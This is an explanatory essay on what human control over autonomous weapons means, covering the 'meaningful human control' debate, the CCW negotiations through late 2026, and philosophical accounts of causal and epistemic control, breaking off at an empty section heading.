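# Causal, epistemic and normative control over weapons

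## Where the demand for human control over weapons came from

Human control over a weapon can mean three things. A person has causal control when their act or order determines whether an effect occurs, such as whether a missile leaves its launcher. They have epistemic control when they know well enough what the weapon will do in the circumstances of its use. Normative control exists when the weapon's behaviour fits the relevant human reasons and values, and would change if they changed. An ordinary rifle shot usually involves all three. The soldier who pulls the trigger can see the person in the sights, and can hold fire if that person raises their hands to surrender. Weapons that find their own targets can leave people with some of these kinds of control but not others, and governments, lawyers and philosophers have argued for more than a decade about which kind people must keep.

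The weapons at issue are autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The user supplies a "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing to attack. According to a description in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific targets or precisely when and where force will be used.

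Diplomats argue over even a short definition. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter on the UN weapons talks, records that the chair of those talks restored the verb "identify" alongside "select and engage" in a draft discussed in January 2026. Some delegations feared that this would narrow the class of weapons covered. If a weapon must do all three things to count, a state could assign one of them to a human and claim that the rules no longer apply.

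### In, on and off the loop

People who write about these weapons often sort them by the human's place relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking it. With a human in the loop, someone takes part in each engagement. For example, the crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper drone watches the video from the ground, picks the target and fires the missile. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack unaided but someone can override it. Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on warships, can search for, track and fire at incoming missiles on its own while a sailor stands by to stop it. With the human off the loop, nobody can take part in the attack or override the weapon after launch. Israel's Harpy, a small drone with a warhead, circles over an area for hours, searches for emissions from air-defence radars and dives into a radar when it detects one. By the definition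 above, the Harpy and Phalanx in its automatic mode are autonomous weapons, but the Reaper is not.

This vocabulary is useful but crude, because it describes a person's position but not what the person can do there. The sailor beside a Phalanx may have only a few seconds to recognise a mistake, and a drone crew could in principle approve whatever a computer proposes. Article 36 therefore supported draft language that also covered weapons needing "only nominal human input after activation", so that adding a token human would not exempt a weapon.

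The loop also usually starts at launch, which leaves out whoever chose the search area, the hour and the target profile. With a Harpy, those are nearly all the decisions humans make. The vocabulary also doesn't specify how much a decision covers, so a human is "in the loop" whether one approval covers a single vehicle or every vehicle in a district.

Off-the-loop attacks may no longer be limited to special cases like radar hunting. Asia Times, citing the New York Times, reports that a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on July 6, 2026, killing three civilians, and that the drone used AI to decide where and when to strike. It is unclear how common such attacks are. Activists in an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), describe a few such uses in conflict zones but no widespread rollout yet.

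### Article 36 and its two premises

Article 36, a small British non-profit named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The full wording, in a paper criticising the UK government's policy on autonomous weapons, was "meaningful human control over individual attacks". In the same year, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. The phrase soon appeared in states' statements at those talks and in an open letter by AI practitioners.

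Three years later Article 36 explained its reasoning in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, an April 2016 background paper for the CCW talks. It argued from two premises. The first is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a human who simply presses a fire button when a computer indicates, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Some human control is therefore necessary, but a causal contribution alone does not provide it, and Article 36 used "meaningful" to refer to whatever else is needed.

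As an argument this is modest. The first premise reports what people widely accept and gives no independent reason why they are right, so someone who thinks a sufficiently accurate machine should be left alone will not be moved by it. The second rules out one case and leaves open what would pass. Article 36 concedes this, and describes the word as a sign that policymakers still have to define the control they require. Its reply to critics who call "meaningful" vague is that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would all leave the same question open. (Whether the word marks a threshold at all, or a point on a scale, is a further dispute.)

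The paper does go some way towards an answer. It lists four elements that together make up control in a given use:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the weapon, the result the commander wants and the setting in which the weapon will operate;
- a human who judges and acts while that information is still fresh, and who may be able to step in later;
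- a framework of accountability.

Much of this list concerns knowledge. On this account, a commander with excellent information and a predictable weapon has epistemic control, and pressing the fire button has little bearing on it.

The words "over individual attacks" are based on a legal argument that later users of the phrase often omit. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, weigh the expected harm to civilians and call the attack off in certain circumstances. Article 36 interprets these duties as falling on humans for each attack. In its view, machines do not apply law. A weapon programmed to fire at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles is running a process, and the commander who anticipates its outcome makes the legal judgement.

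Article 36 warns that autonomy will stretch the idea of "an attack". If one launch can cover a whole region for a day, a commander could make one less informed judgement where the law now expects many. This seems the strongest part of the paper, because it does not depend on how good the technology becomes. Its weakness is that the law does not say how large an attack may be, as Article 36 admits.

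### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States has kept to its own formula. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and which the Biden administration revised in 2023, calls for weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". (The operator handles the weapon during use; the commander orders its use and sets the limits.)

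Both "appropriate" and "judgment" depart from Article 36's formula. "Appropriate" lets the level vary with the weapon, the mission and the setting, and "judgment" applies the requirement to the decision rather than the machine. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the US delegation argued that judgment over force is distinct from control over a weapon, since an operator could control every function of a weapon and still approve strikes by reflex. It added that automation can sometimes carry out a commander's decision more faithfully than manual control would.

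Although a person can control a weapon closely and still judge badly, judgement without control is also not enough. A commander might deliberate with great care and have no control over what the weapon does an hour later. Article 36 notes in passing that some form of control is necessary simply to act on the judgement that the law demands.

The American directive may soon change. Tan (2026), relaying Washington Post reporting for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, writes that President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update within 90 days. By late September the government had not published a new version, so the 2023 text was still the latest public one.

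### The wording in Geneva

Negotiators at the CCW settled on a phrase that combines judgement and control. Since 2024 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) had been working through drafts of a "rolling text". The July 2024 version used the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement". By November, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the draft would have prohibited the use of systems that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". In a joint paper the following year, a group of states noted "growing convergence" around "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (CCW, 2025), and the December draft uses that wording (CCW GGE on LAWS, *Rolling Text*, 2025).

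The result looks like a compromise, with "appropriate" and "judgement" from the American vocabulary and "control" from the other side. Not everyone objected to the wording. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the two phrases as interchangeable and puts more weight on how the text describes the control than on which phrase it uses.

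The dispute was over that characterisation. The July 2026 draft backed its paragraph on human judgement and control with specific measures and a separate requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the requirements on testing, predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful.

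The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes, and the references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations were removed. Tan reports that a provision for humans to review AI-identified targets before a strike was also deleted. Several of the deleted provisions resemble ones in the Pentagon's own 2023 directive.

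The cuts kept the word "control" but weakened its epistemic and normative senses, removing much of the language about what the user must know and the mention of ethics. However, Robert in den Bosch, the group's Dutch chair, said when he presented the report that its measures on risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons. His remarks are in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Russia endorsed human control and added that states should decide for themselves what forms it takes.

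### What the November 2026 conference decided

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended before dawn on 21 November. Supporters of a treaty arrived with some momentum. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of them a great military power, had proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and around 100 countries backed binding rules, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International. The US, Russia and Israel were opposed. Since the convention works by consensus, any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

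The conference gave the expert group a two-year mandate, for 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist, a legal news service, reports that states put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the account is specific. At about two in the morning, the text read "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three the text read "elaborate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

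The conference's Swiss president called the deal a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a negotiating mandate and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control", so Article 36's phrase is still in use after thirteen years. The conference left the expert group to decide whether to address what the phrase requires.

### A munition in a valley

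An invented case helps distinguish the three senses. A commander has reports of enemy tanks in a farming valley and orders an anti-tank munition launched. An operator enters the valley's boundaries and a one-hour time limit, then fires. The munition flies back and forth, searching for anything that matches its target profile: a certain shape on radar, a certain engine sound and a certain vibration in the ground. When all three match, it attacks. The simplest version has no radio link, so nobody can call it back. Farmers also live in the valley, and some drive heavy machines.

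This case is easier in one respect, because a tank is military by nature. The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to such objects, which also include warships and radars, because they are much less likely to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes than, say, a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. The difficulty in the valley is therefore mostly recognizing the target and dealing with changes after launch. Article 36 argues that, for places of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer search reduce predictability and therefore control. The commander's knowledge of the valley dates from launch, and a farmer may have started the harvest in the fifty minutes since.

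Talk of control in such a case is full of counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if things were different. "If the commander had withheld the order, that tank would still be standing" bears on causal control. For epistemic control, the commander needs to know what the munition would do if a combine harvester came over the ridge, whether or not one ever does. For normative control, the relevant counterfactuals concern reasons, such as whether the munition would still have struck if the tank's crew had been trying to surrender.

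The record of what happened may not settle such questions. Suppose the munition destroys two tanks during the hour and hits nothing else. This could happen because it can tell a tank from a harvester, or because it cannot but the farmers happened to stay at home.

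## Causal control and what an order or a trigger settles

In the simplest sense, a person has causal control over an outcome when their action determines whether it happens. A person at a light switch controls the lamp because it comes on if they press the switch and stays off if they don't. They would not fully control it if the lamp came on at dusk regardless, or if the switch worked only on some evenings. The same test applies to a commander giving an order or an operator pulling a trigger.

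### Causing a strike without controlling it

Philosophers have used difference-making mainly to explain causation, and their problem cases show why causing something is not enough for controlling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the best-known theory, David Lewis's from 1973, and its difficulties. Lewis began with causal dependence, in which one event would happen if another did and would not happen if the other did not.

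Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills the dictator. The second is ready to fire but holds back after seeing the first pull the trigger. The first assassin plainly caused the death, but the dictator would have died that day anyway.

Military organisations have many such backups. Suppose the operator in the valley refuses to launch the munition, and the commander hands the controls to a colleague who will. If the first operator had fired, that would have caused the launch but not settled whether one took place. The commander's order would have settled it, because neither operator would have fired without one.

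Raising the probability of an effect is also not enough to control it. In another of Lewis's examples, someone wires a bomb to a Geiger counter so that it explodes if the counter registers enough clicks within ten minutes. If we add a dial that sets how many clicks are enough, a person can turn it to make an explosion more likely. If they do and the bomb explodes, turning the dial was a cause of the explosion, but the bomb might have exploded at the old setting anyway, and it might not have exploded at the new one.

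A third problem is luck. Under Lewis's theory, if two events both happened, it is true that the second would happen if the first did. The theory assesses such statements in the possible world most like the actual one, and no world is more like the actual world than itself. So if the operator launched the munition and it hit a tank by fluke, "if the operator launched it, it would hit that tank" is still true under the theory.

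Waldrop (2022), in *A Problem for Counterfactual Sufficiency*, shows why this is awkward for claims about what people can bring about. In a case taken from McKay and Johnson, Sally could toss a fair coin but doesn't. By tossing it, she could ensure that it lands heads or tails, but she could not ensure either one in particular, and tossing it would not change that. But if she does toss it and it lands heads, the automatic rule makes it true that it would land heads if she tossed it, so she seems to have had the power to ensure heads after all. Waldrop proves that these judgments about Sally, the automatic rule and the usual test for what someone can bring about cannot all be right.

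Not everyone accepts the lesson philosophers usually draw from the coin. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) argues that the lesson depends on denying the principle, from Robert Stalnaker's rival theory, that either the coin would land heads if tossed or it would not. A definition of control can avoid much of this dispute by considering many possible situations instead of one.

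### Robust tracking control

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, offers such a definition in reply to an argument about blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, had asked who would be responsible if an artificially intelligent weapon committed an atrocity. As Himmelreich reconstructs the argument, the commander cannot be responsible because the commander did not control the machine's decision. Himmelreich replies that the commander did control something, which the definition is meant to identify.

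A person has "robust tracking control" over whether an outcome occurs if:

1. there is an order the person can give;
2. the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if they gave it;
3. the outcome would occur in none of those situations if they did not.

The outcome "tracks" the order if it varies with the order across actual and possible circumstances. The tracking is "robust" if it holds in every similar situation, so one lucky hit is not enough. An "order" can be anything that sets the weapon to work, including a trigger pull. Himmelreich models the definition on what Fischer and Ravizza call regulative control, which includes the power to bring about a different outcome.

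In a footnote, Himmelreich presents these conditions as sufficient for control but does not claim that they are necessary, so someone who fails the test might still have control. But Himmelreich later uses the test to show that commanders lack control over certain outcomes, so it is fairest to read the conditions as also necessary.

In the first case, Command 1, a commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb a particular enemy compound at a particular time, and it does. Himmelreich assumes that the weapon is reliable and that no second commander is in charge of the same area, which rules out a backup like the second assassin. The weapon would then bomb the compound in every similar situation in which the commander gave the order, and in none in which the commander did not. The commander therefore controls whether the weapon bombs the compound, so the claim that nobody ever controls what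 autonomous weapons do is false.

In Command 2, the commander orders a drone to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets, and then has no contact with it. The drone finds something that it must attack at once or not at all, classifies it as a legitimate target and bombs it. The classification is correct and nothing has gone wrong. Yet the commander did not control the bombing of that target, because in similar situations the same order would have led the drone to bomb something else, or nothing.

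Himmelreich distinguishes two outcomes here. In A, the "particular" outcome, the drone bombs this target. In B, the "probabilistic" outcome, the drone bombs some target or none. The commander controls B but not A. Each outcome can be thought of as a set of possible worlds, and B occurs in every world in which A does.

The table illustrates this with invented counts. It shows in how many of 100 similar situations the outcome would occur if the person acted, and in how many it would occur if they did not. The last row is the valley launch with a second operator standing by.

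| Outcome | If the person acts | If they do not | Do they control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command 1: the weapon bombs the compound | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Command 2: the drone bombs this target (A) | 30 | 0 | No |
| Command 2: the drone bombs at least one target | 75 | 0 | No |
| Command 2: the drone flies, and bombs some target or none (B) | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Valley: the munition launches, with a second operator ready to fire | 100 | 100 | No |

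The first operator in the valley fails the test because holding back would not prevent the launch. The commander in Command 2 has the opposite problem. Keeping the drone on the ground guarantees that it does not bomb the target, but no available order guarantees that it does. The commander therefore has half of what control over each particular strike requires, and can be sure of sparing one target only by giving up the whole mission.

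Himmelreich supports the distinction with the case Random Killing. A killer has two victims and a machine that kills exactly one of them at random. The killer runs it and one victim dies. The killer had no control over which victim died, but did control whether one of them would. Nobody would excuse the killer just because chance picked the victim. Himmelreich concludes that control over the broader outcome is enough to help ground responsibility, and accepts the consequence that the commander in Command 2 is answerable for taking a risk but not, strictly, for bombing that target.

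In the case that prompted the argument, a commander sends out a drone with orders to patrol and engage legitimate targets, and it mistakenly bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have indicated that they want to surrender. Suppose it would do this in 2 of 100 similar situations. The case has the same structure as Command 2, except that the result contradicts the order. Himmelreich argues that this difference does not matter, because control over a risk does not require that things turn out as one hoped. A mountain rescue commander who sends rangers after an injured climber, and loses both the climber and a ranger, can still be asked to justify the attempt.

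### Whether control over outcome B is trivial

Outcome B, "the drone bombs some target or none", covers almost anything that could follow the order, including a strike on a school. Taken literally, it occurs even if no order is given and the drone never leaves its hangar, so the commander would not control it. Himmelreich therefore stipulates that both outcomes include the drone's deployment.

This rescues the claim, but it reduces control over outcome B to control over whether the drone is deployed. A deployed drone always bombs some target or none, so B occurs if and only if the commander deploys the drone. The commander would therefore have the same control over B whether the drone could tell tanks from tractors or bombed at random.

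Some writers think causal control is enough. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that commanders have the control needed for responsibility because they had a choice whether to activate the weapon. But almost anyone who launches a weapon has that choice, so it can't help distinguish weapons under human control from weapons that are not.

Random Killing doesn't help either. Once the killer starts the machine, one of the two will die, so the broader outcome rules out both surviving. Nothing comparable is true in Command 2. The nearest equivalent is that the drone bombs at least one target, but this happens in only 75 of the 100 situations, so the commander does not control it. At one point Himmelreich describes outcome B as the drone being deployed and bombing some target, without the "or none". That would make the two cases match, but the commander would then not control B.

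A better version says that the commander controls the chance itself. Lewis did something similar to handle causes that work only by chance, with statements like "if this happened, the probability of that would be such-and-such". In the invented example, the chance that the drone bombs at least one target is 75% if the commander gives the order and zero otherwise. The chance that it bombs surrendering soldiers is 2% with the order and zero without it. These statements are not trivial, since the chances would be different for a worse drone. They also fit better than outcome B with Himmelreich's summary of the argument, which is that the commander has control over "a risk of harm".

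### Which situations count as similar

The definition also depends heavily on which situations count as "relevantly similar". Himmelreich leaves this open, noting that doing so is standard for definitions of this kind. Real weapons sometimes fail, so the choice can decide a case. If a bomb release jams in 3 of the 100 situations, the count for Command 1 drops to 97 and the commander no longer controls the bombing of the compound. If malfunctions don't count as similar situations, the commander does control it.

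Narrowing the set has the opposite effect in Command 2. Suppose the set includes only situations in which every vehicle, cloud and line of code is as it actually was. If the drone's software always gives the same output for the same input, the drone will then bomb the same target 100 times out of 100, so the commander controls outcome A after all. If the set contains only the actual situation, any fluke counts as control, which the word "robust" was meant to prevent.

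One way to fix the set of similar situations is to include only those in which the weapon is supposed to work. This adapts a proposal by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, described in Oimann (2023), *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, that compares autonomous weapons with bridges. A bridge must withstand conditions up to an agreed tolerance level, which may exclude a storm that comes once in a century. Simpson and Müller were writing about who is to blame for accidents, but the same approach can be applied to control. However, someone has to set the level. If a ministry wrote a weapon's specification so narrowly that it excluded every difficult situation, its commanders would count as having control even though the weapon behaved exactly as before.

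Another option is to include every situation that the commander could not have told apart from the actual one when giving the order. The commander in Command 2 doesn't know where the vehicles are, so situations where they are somewhere else belong in the set, however predictable the software is. This seems closer to what people mean by control, since nobody can tailor an order to details they can't detect. But it makes causal control depend on what the commander knows, when the notion was supposed to be purely causal. Two commanders could send the same drone over the same region with the same order, and one could have more causal control because they had a better map.

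### Controlling a risk and controlling a weapon

Even if these problems were solved and the commander did control the risk, it wouldn't follow that the commander controlled the weapon. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, use the example of a drunk driver to illustrate a "control gap", in which an agent's actual causal control falls short of the control it morally ought to have or, in a machine's case, imitate. Earlier in the evening, while still sober, the driver could decide whether to drink and drive, and so settled whether other people would face the danger. By Himmelreich's test, the driver had control over that risk, but nobody would say that the car was under control when the driver was drunk at the wheel an hour later.

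A commander who launches the drone in Command 2 is in much the same position, though the risk may be far smaller and easier to justify. The order settles whether people in the region are exposed to the drone, but not what the drone does to them.

An obvious reply is that artillery is no different. Shells drift, so a gunner controls only the chance of hitting a given spot. If control over a risk isn't control over a weapon, it seems that gunners don't control artillery either. In a passage that Himmelreich quotes, Sparrow likens using weapons that are merely unpredictable to firing long-range artillery, and says that responsibility stays with the commanding officer.

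But the gunner controls where the risk falls as well as whether there is one. Moving the aim point a kilometre west moves the danger a kilometre west too. Turning Lewis's dial changes the chance of an explosion by degrees, whereas an ordinary switch only turns the danger on or off. A commander who can direct the danger towards some things and away from others has something more like a dial than a switch, and it is natural to say that this commander has more control over the weapon than one who can only choose whether to launch.

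Writers disagree about how much control is enough. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that a control gap exists exactly when the risk to others is morally unacceptable, so a safe enough drone would have no gap even if nobody could say which target it would bomb next. The philosopher Seumas Miller similarly argues that the unpredictability of autonomous weapons, even self-learning ones, does not necessarily prevent meaningful human control. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, whom Himmelreich cites as opponents, set a stricter standard that forbids a weapon to go from one attack to the next without a human order. Command 2 fails that standard however small the risk. The stricter view fits the original demand for control "over individual attacks", while the more permissive one mainly concerns whether the weapon is safe to use, which it could be without anyone directing it.

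### What the definition leaves out

Someone can have robust tracking control without knowing it. Suppose an officer reads a code word over the radio, believing it is part of a drill. The word is live, and reading it launches a missile that destroys a bridge. In all similar situations, the missile would have launched if the officer read the word and would not have launched if the officer stayed silent. The officer controlled the destruction of the bridge as fully as the commander in Command 1 controlled the bombing of the compound.

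Himmelreich treats knowledge as a separate condition of responsibility, and thinks commanders will usually meet it because anyone can foresee that a weapon might make mistakes. *The Start Button Problem* makes the same argument. But that takes very little knowledge. The commander in the valley could foresee mistakes without having any idea whether the munition can tell a tank from a combine harvester.

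The definition also sets no condition on what the order says or whether the outcome matches it. Suppose a software fault makes a weapon always strike the building to the north of the one the commander names. By naming a warehouse, the commander then has perfect control over whether the weapon bombs the clinic just north of it. On a rival account, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, the weapon would have to respond to moral reasons. Nor does it matter how well founded the order was. A commander who picked a compound after a night spent checking the intelligence would have the same control over whether the weapon bombs it as one who picked it at random.

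## Epistemic control and what the user knows about the weapon

An officer who reads out a live code word, thinking it is part of a drill, has full causal control over the missile strike that follows but no epistemic control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, list ignorance among the reasons why causal influence may not be enough. They argue that a person can contribute a great deal to an operation without being able to appreciate "the real capabilities of the system". A user may also need to know things other than the weapon's capabilities.

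### Four objects of knowledge

The commander who sends the anti-tank munition into the farming valley could know more or less about four things:

- the mechanism, meaning how the munition uses radar, sound and vibration to find targets;
- the track record, meaning how often it has struck the right things and spared the wrong ones, in tests or in earlier use;
- the scene, meaning what is in the valley now and what may enter it within the hour;
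- the outcome, meaning what this munition will do in this valley.

Epistemic control depends on whether the user can predict the outcome of using the weapon. The evidence for that prediction includes how the weapon works, how it has performed before and what is in the area, but different people often know each of these. Suppose an engineer at the factory knows that any heavy diesel vehicle on tracks can match the target profile, and the commander knows that the harvest started this morning with tracked machines. Together they know enough to expect a strike on a combine harvester, but neither will expect one if they never speak. Even a good test report wouldn't help them if the testers never tried the munition on harvesters.

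### Predictability, reliability and understandability

A weapon is predictable to a user who can tell in advance what it will do in the circumstances of its use. It is reliable if it does what its makers intend in a high proportion of cases under stated conditions. It is understandable if people can follow how its sensor signals lead to its actions. Diplomats tend to list these terms together, but a weapon can have any one of these properties without the other two.

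Imagine a sealed guided bomb that always lands a kilometre north of its aim point, for reasons nobody can work out. It is predictable for anyone who has watched it fall a few times, but it is not reliable, since it always misses, and nobody understands it. (A crew could still use it by aiming a kilometre south.)

A hypothetical drone patrols a large region using a neural network trained on millions of images. In trials, 99 of every 100 things it struck were legitimate targets. The drone is reliable, but nobody can say which target it will strike next or which features of an image lead it to attack.

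An old landmine with a corroded fuse is understandable but not predictable. Anyone can understand how its pressure plate works, but nobody can predict who will step on it or whether it will go off. The example is relevant because the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) classes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

A weapon's predictability depends on what its user knows. The bomb is predictable for a crew that has seen it fall but not for a new crew. Reliability doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge. A weapon could be highly reliable without anybody knowing it, and its reliability would then give the user no epistemic control.

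### Knowing that no children are at the target

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, applies the theory of knowledge to soldiers, machines and teams of both. On the traditional account, someone knows a thing if it is true, they believe it and they have good grounds for believing it. In 1963, the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that these conditions are not enough, and Devitt gives a military example. A combatant in a tank is taking aim at a building when a normally reliable data feed shows civilians walking in front of it. An adversary has faked the feed, but by coincidence civilians really are walking past. The combatant has a true belief and good grounds for it, but would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty.

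Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that to know something, a person's belief must "track" the fact, much as an outcome has to track an order in Himmelreich's definition of control. Suppose a user believes that no children are at a target. On Nozick's account, the user knows this if:

1. no children are there;
2. the user believes that none are there;
3. if there were children there, the user would not believe that there were none;
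4. if there were none, the user would believe that there were none.

Philosophers call the third condition "sensitivity" and the fourth "adherence". Nozick meant adherence to cover situations slightly different from the actual one, so a true belief doesn't automatically satisfy it.

Suppose the target is a radio mast in a village square. Drone footage from two hours ago shows an empty square, so the user believes that no children are there. No children have come since, so the belief is true, and it is fairly reasonable. But if some children had wandered in an hour ago, the user would still believe that there were none, so the belief fails the sensitivity condition. Live video would fix this for children in the open, but not for children under a market awning.

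Adherence fails if the user relies on an alarm for children that goats often set off, because on many days without children it would sound and the user would believe that some were there. So even if the alarm is correctly silent today, the user does not know, on Nozick's account, that the square is free of children. This requirement seems too strict for decisions about weapons. If the alarm always sounds when a child is present, its silence is an excellent reason to believe that there are none. A failure of sensitivity is also more serious than a failure of adherence, since it can lead the user to kill children, rather than to forgo a strike.

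Autonomous weapons make sensitivity harder to achieve because the user has to form a belief at launch about conditions at the moment of the strike. If the munition attacks fifty minutes into its search, nothing that happened in those fifty minutes can have influenced what the commander believed at launch. The commander can only rely on something that will keep children away for the whole hour, such as a fence. According to the ICRC, militaries use most of their current autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or put up barriers to keep civilians out.

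Enemies can interfere with sensitivity too. In a war, the other side may have the means and motive to replace a live video feed with old footage of an empty square, which would be far-fetched in peacetime. Devitt expects adversaries to try to feed autonomous weapons false information about the world. Whether the user would have noticed the children then depends partly on how well the enemy can fake video.

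### The same test results in two places

Nozick's conditions apply to one belief at a time, but an autonomous weapon uses the same recogniser on everything it comes across, so what a user can conclude from a match also depends on the mix of things in the area.

Suppose tests show that a recogniser flags 95% of tanks and 2% of other vehicles. It searches a valley that contains 10 tanks and 990 civilian vehicles. On average, it will flag 9.5 of the tanks and 19.8 of the civilian vehicles, so only about 32% of the flagged vehicles will be tanks. If it instead searches an army depot with 10 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, about 98% of the flagged vehicles will be tanks.

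| | Valley | Depot |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks present | 10 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 990 | 10 |
| Tanks flagged, on average | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged, on average | 19.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are tanks | 32% | 98% |

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a flagged vehicle is a tank are the odds before the flag multiplied by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. In the valley, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to about 0.48 to 1. At the depot, they start at 1 to 1 and rise to 47.5 to 1. The tests supply only the multiplier, so the user has to get the starting odds elsewhere. A commander who takes the manual's "95%" for the chance that a flagged vehicle is a tank will be roughly right at the depot but badly wrong in the valley.

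To do as well in the valley as at the depot, the recogniser would have to flag only about one civilian vehicle in 5,000, instead of one in 50. Moving 980 civilian vehicles out of the valley would achieve the same result without changing the recogniser. Another option is to require a match from a second sensor. If the second sensor had the same error rates as the first, and its errors were independent, about 96% of the vehicles that both flagged would be tanks. But if both sensors misidentified the same harvesters as tanks, the second might add almost nothing.

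The example also shows a limit of Nozick's account as a guide for users. Sensitivity requires that the recogniser would not have flagged the vehicle if it had not been a tank. The recogniser leaves 98% of civilian vehicles unflagged, both in the valley and at the depot. Its flags are therefore equally sensitive in both places, but two out of three flags in the valley are wrong.

Devitt's own proposal, a "Bayesian virtue epistemology", handles this better, because a Bayesian starts from how likely something was before the evidence came in. The "virtue" part concerns whether a belief comes from competence or luck. Devitt makes a similar point about control by comparing an expert archer, who senses the changing wind and shoots during a lull, with a novice who shoots rashly.

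### What users would have to know under the proposed rules

In a position paper first published in October 2025, the ICRC accepts that users cannot know in advance what an autonomous weapon will strike. It holds that commanders must still assess beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and period of use, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. In its view, they can do this only under strict constraints that keep the number of possible outcomes small.

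On this approach, a commander doesn't need to know which strike will happen if they know that any strike that could happen would be acceptable. A warship's crew may not know which missile their gun will fire at next, but they may know that only missiles fly so fast and low towards the ship in that area.

The standard is very demanding on land. Taken literally, it might exclude any area with even one civilian vehicle, since a recogniser with a 2% false-alarm rate could flag that vehicle. The ICRC seems willing to accept this, because it wants to confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

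Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, wrote *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The guidelines emphasize knowledge of the place under attack. They require whoever launches an attack to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of that place, and to be able to notice and respond to anything that has changed since the planning. The remaining conditions are active mental participation, enough time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack quickly.

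None of these conditions covers how the weapon works or how reliable it is. This makes some sense for the weapons Sharkey would allow, because a human decides on each target and the outcome depends mostly on that decision. But the weapon's track record still matters, since a missile can miss. The requirement of "full" awareness is also demanding, since a soldier with a rifle usually has less.

Diplomats have paid more attention to the weapon itself. In a 2018 passage that Devitt quotes, delegations said operators must know a weapon's characteristics, be assured that these suit the environment and have "sufficient and reliable information on them". The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS called for testing, realistic simulations and training, so that people understand what the weapons can and cannot do. It also called for the weapons' effects to be "adequately anticipated and controlled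 by those responsible for their use".

According to the ICRC, by July 2026 the draft also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The word "adequately" left open how much of each was enough. Traceability here usually means that people can reconstruct afterwards how the system reached a result. This helps investigators more than the commander, who has to decide before the strike, although their findings from one strike can inform the next.

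The group's final report may have made it harder to say what the user is supposed to know about. It characterises an autonomous weapon as a "combination" of weapons and technological components "operating together". Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, different components may identify, validate and attack the target as circumstances change. It concludes that people cannot necessarily determine in advance which combination makes up the weapon. A commander might then know the mechanism and track record of one combination but end up using another.

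### Opaque models and learning after launch

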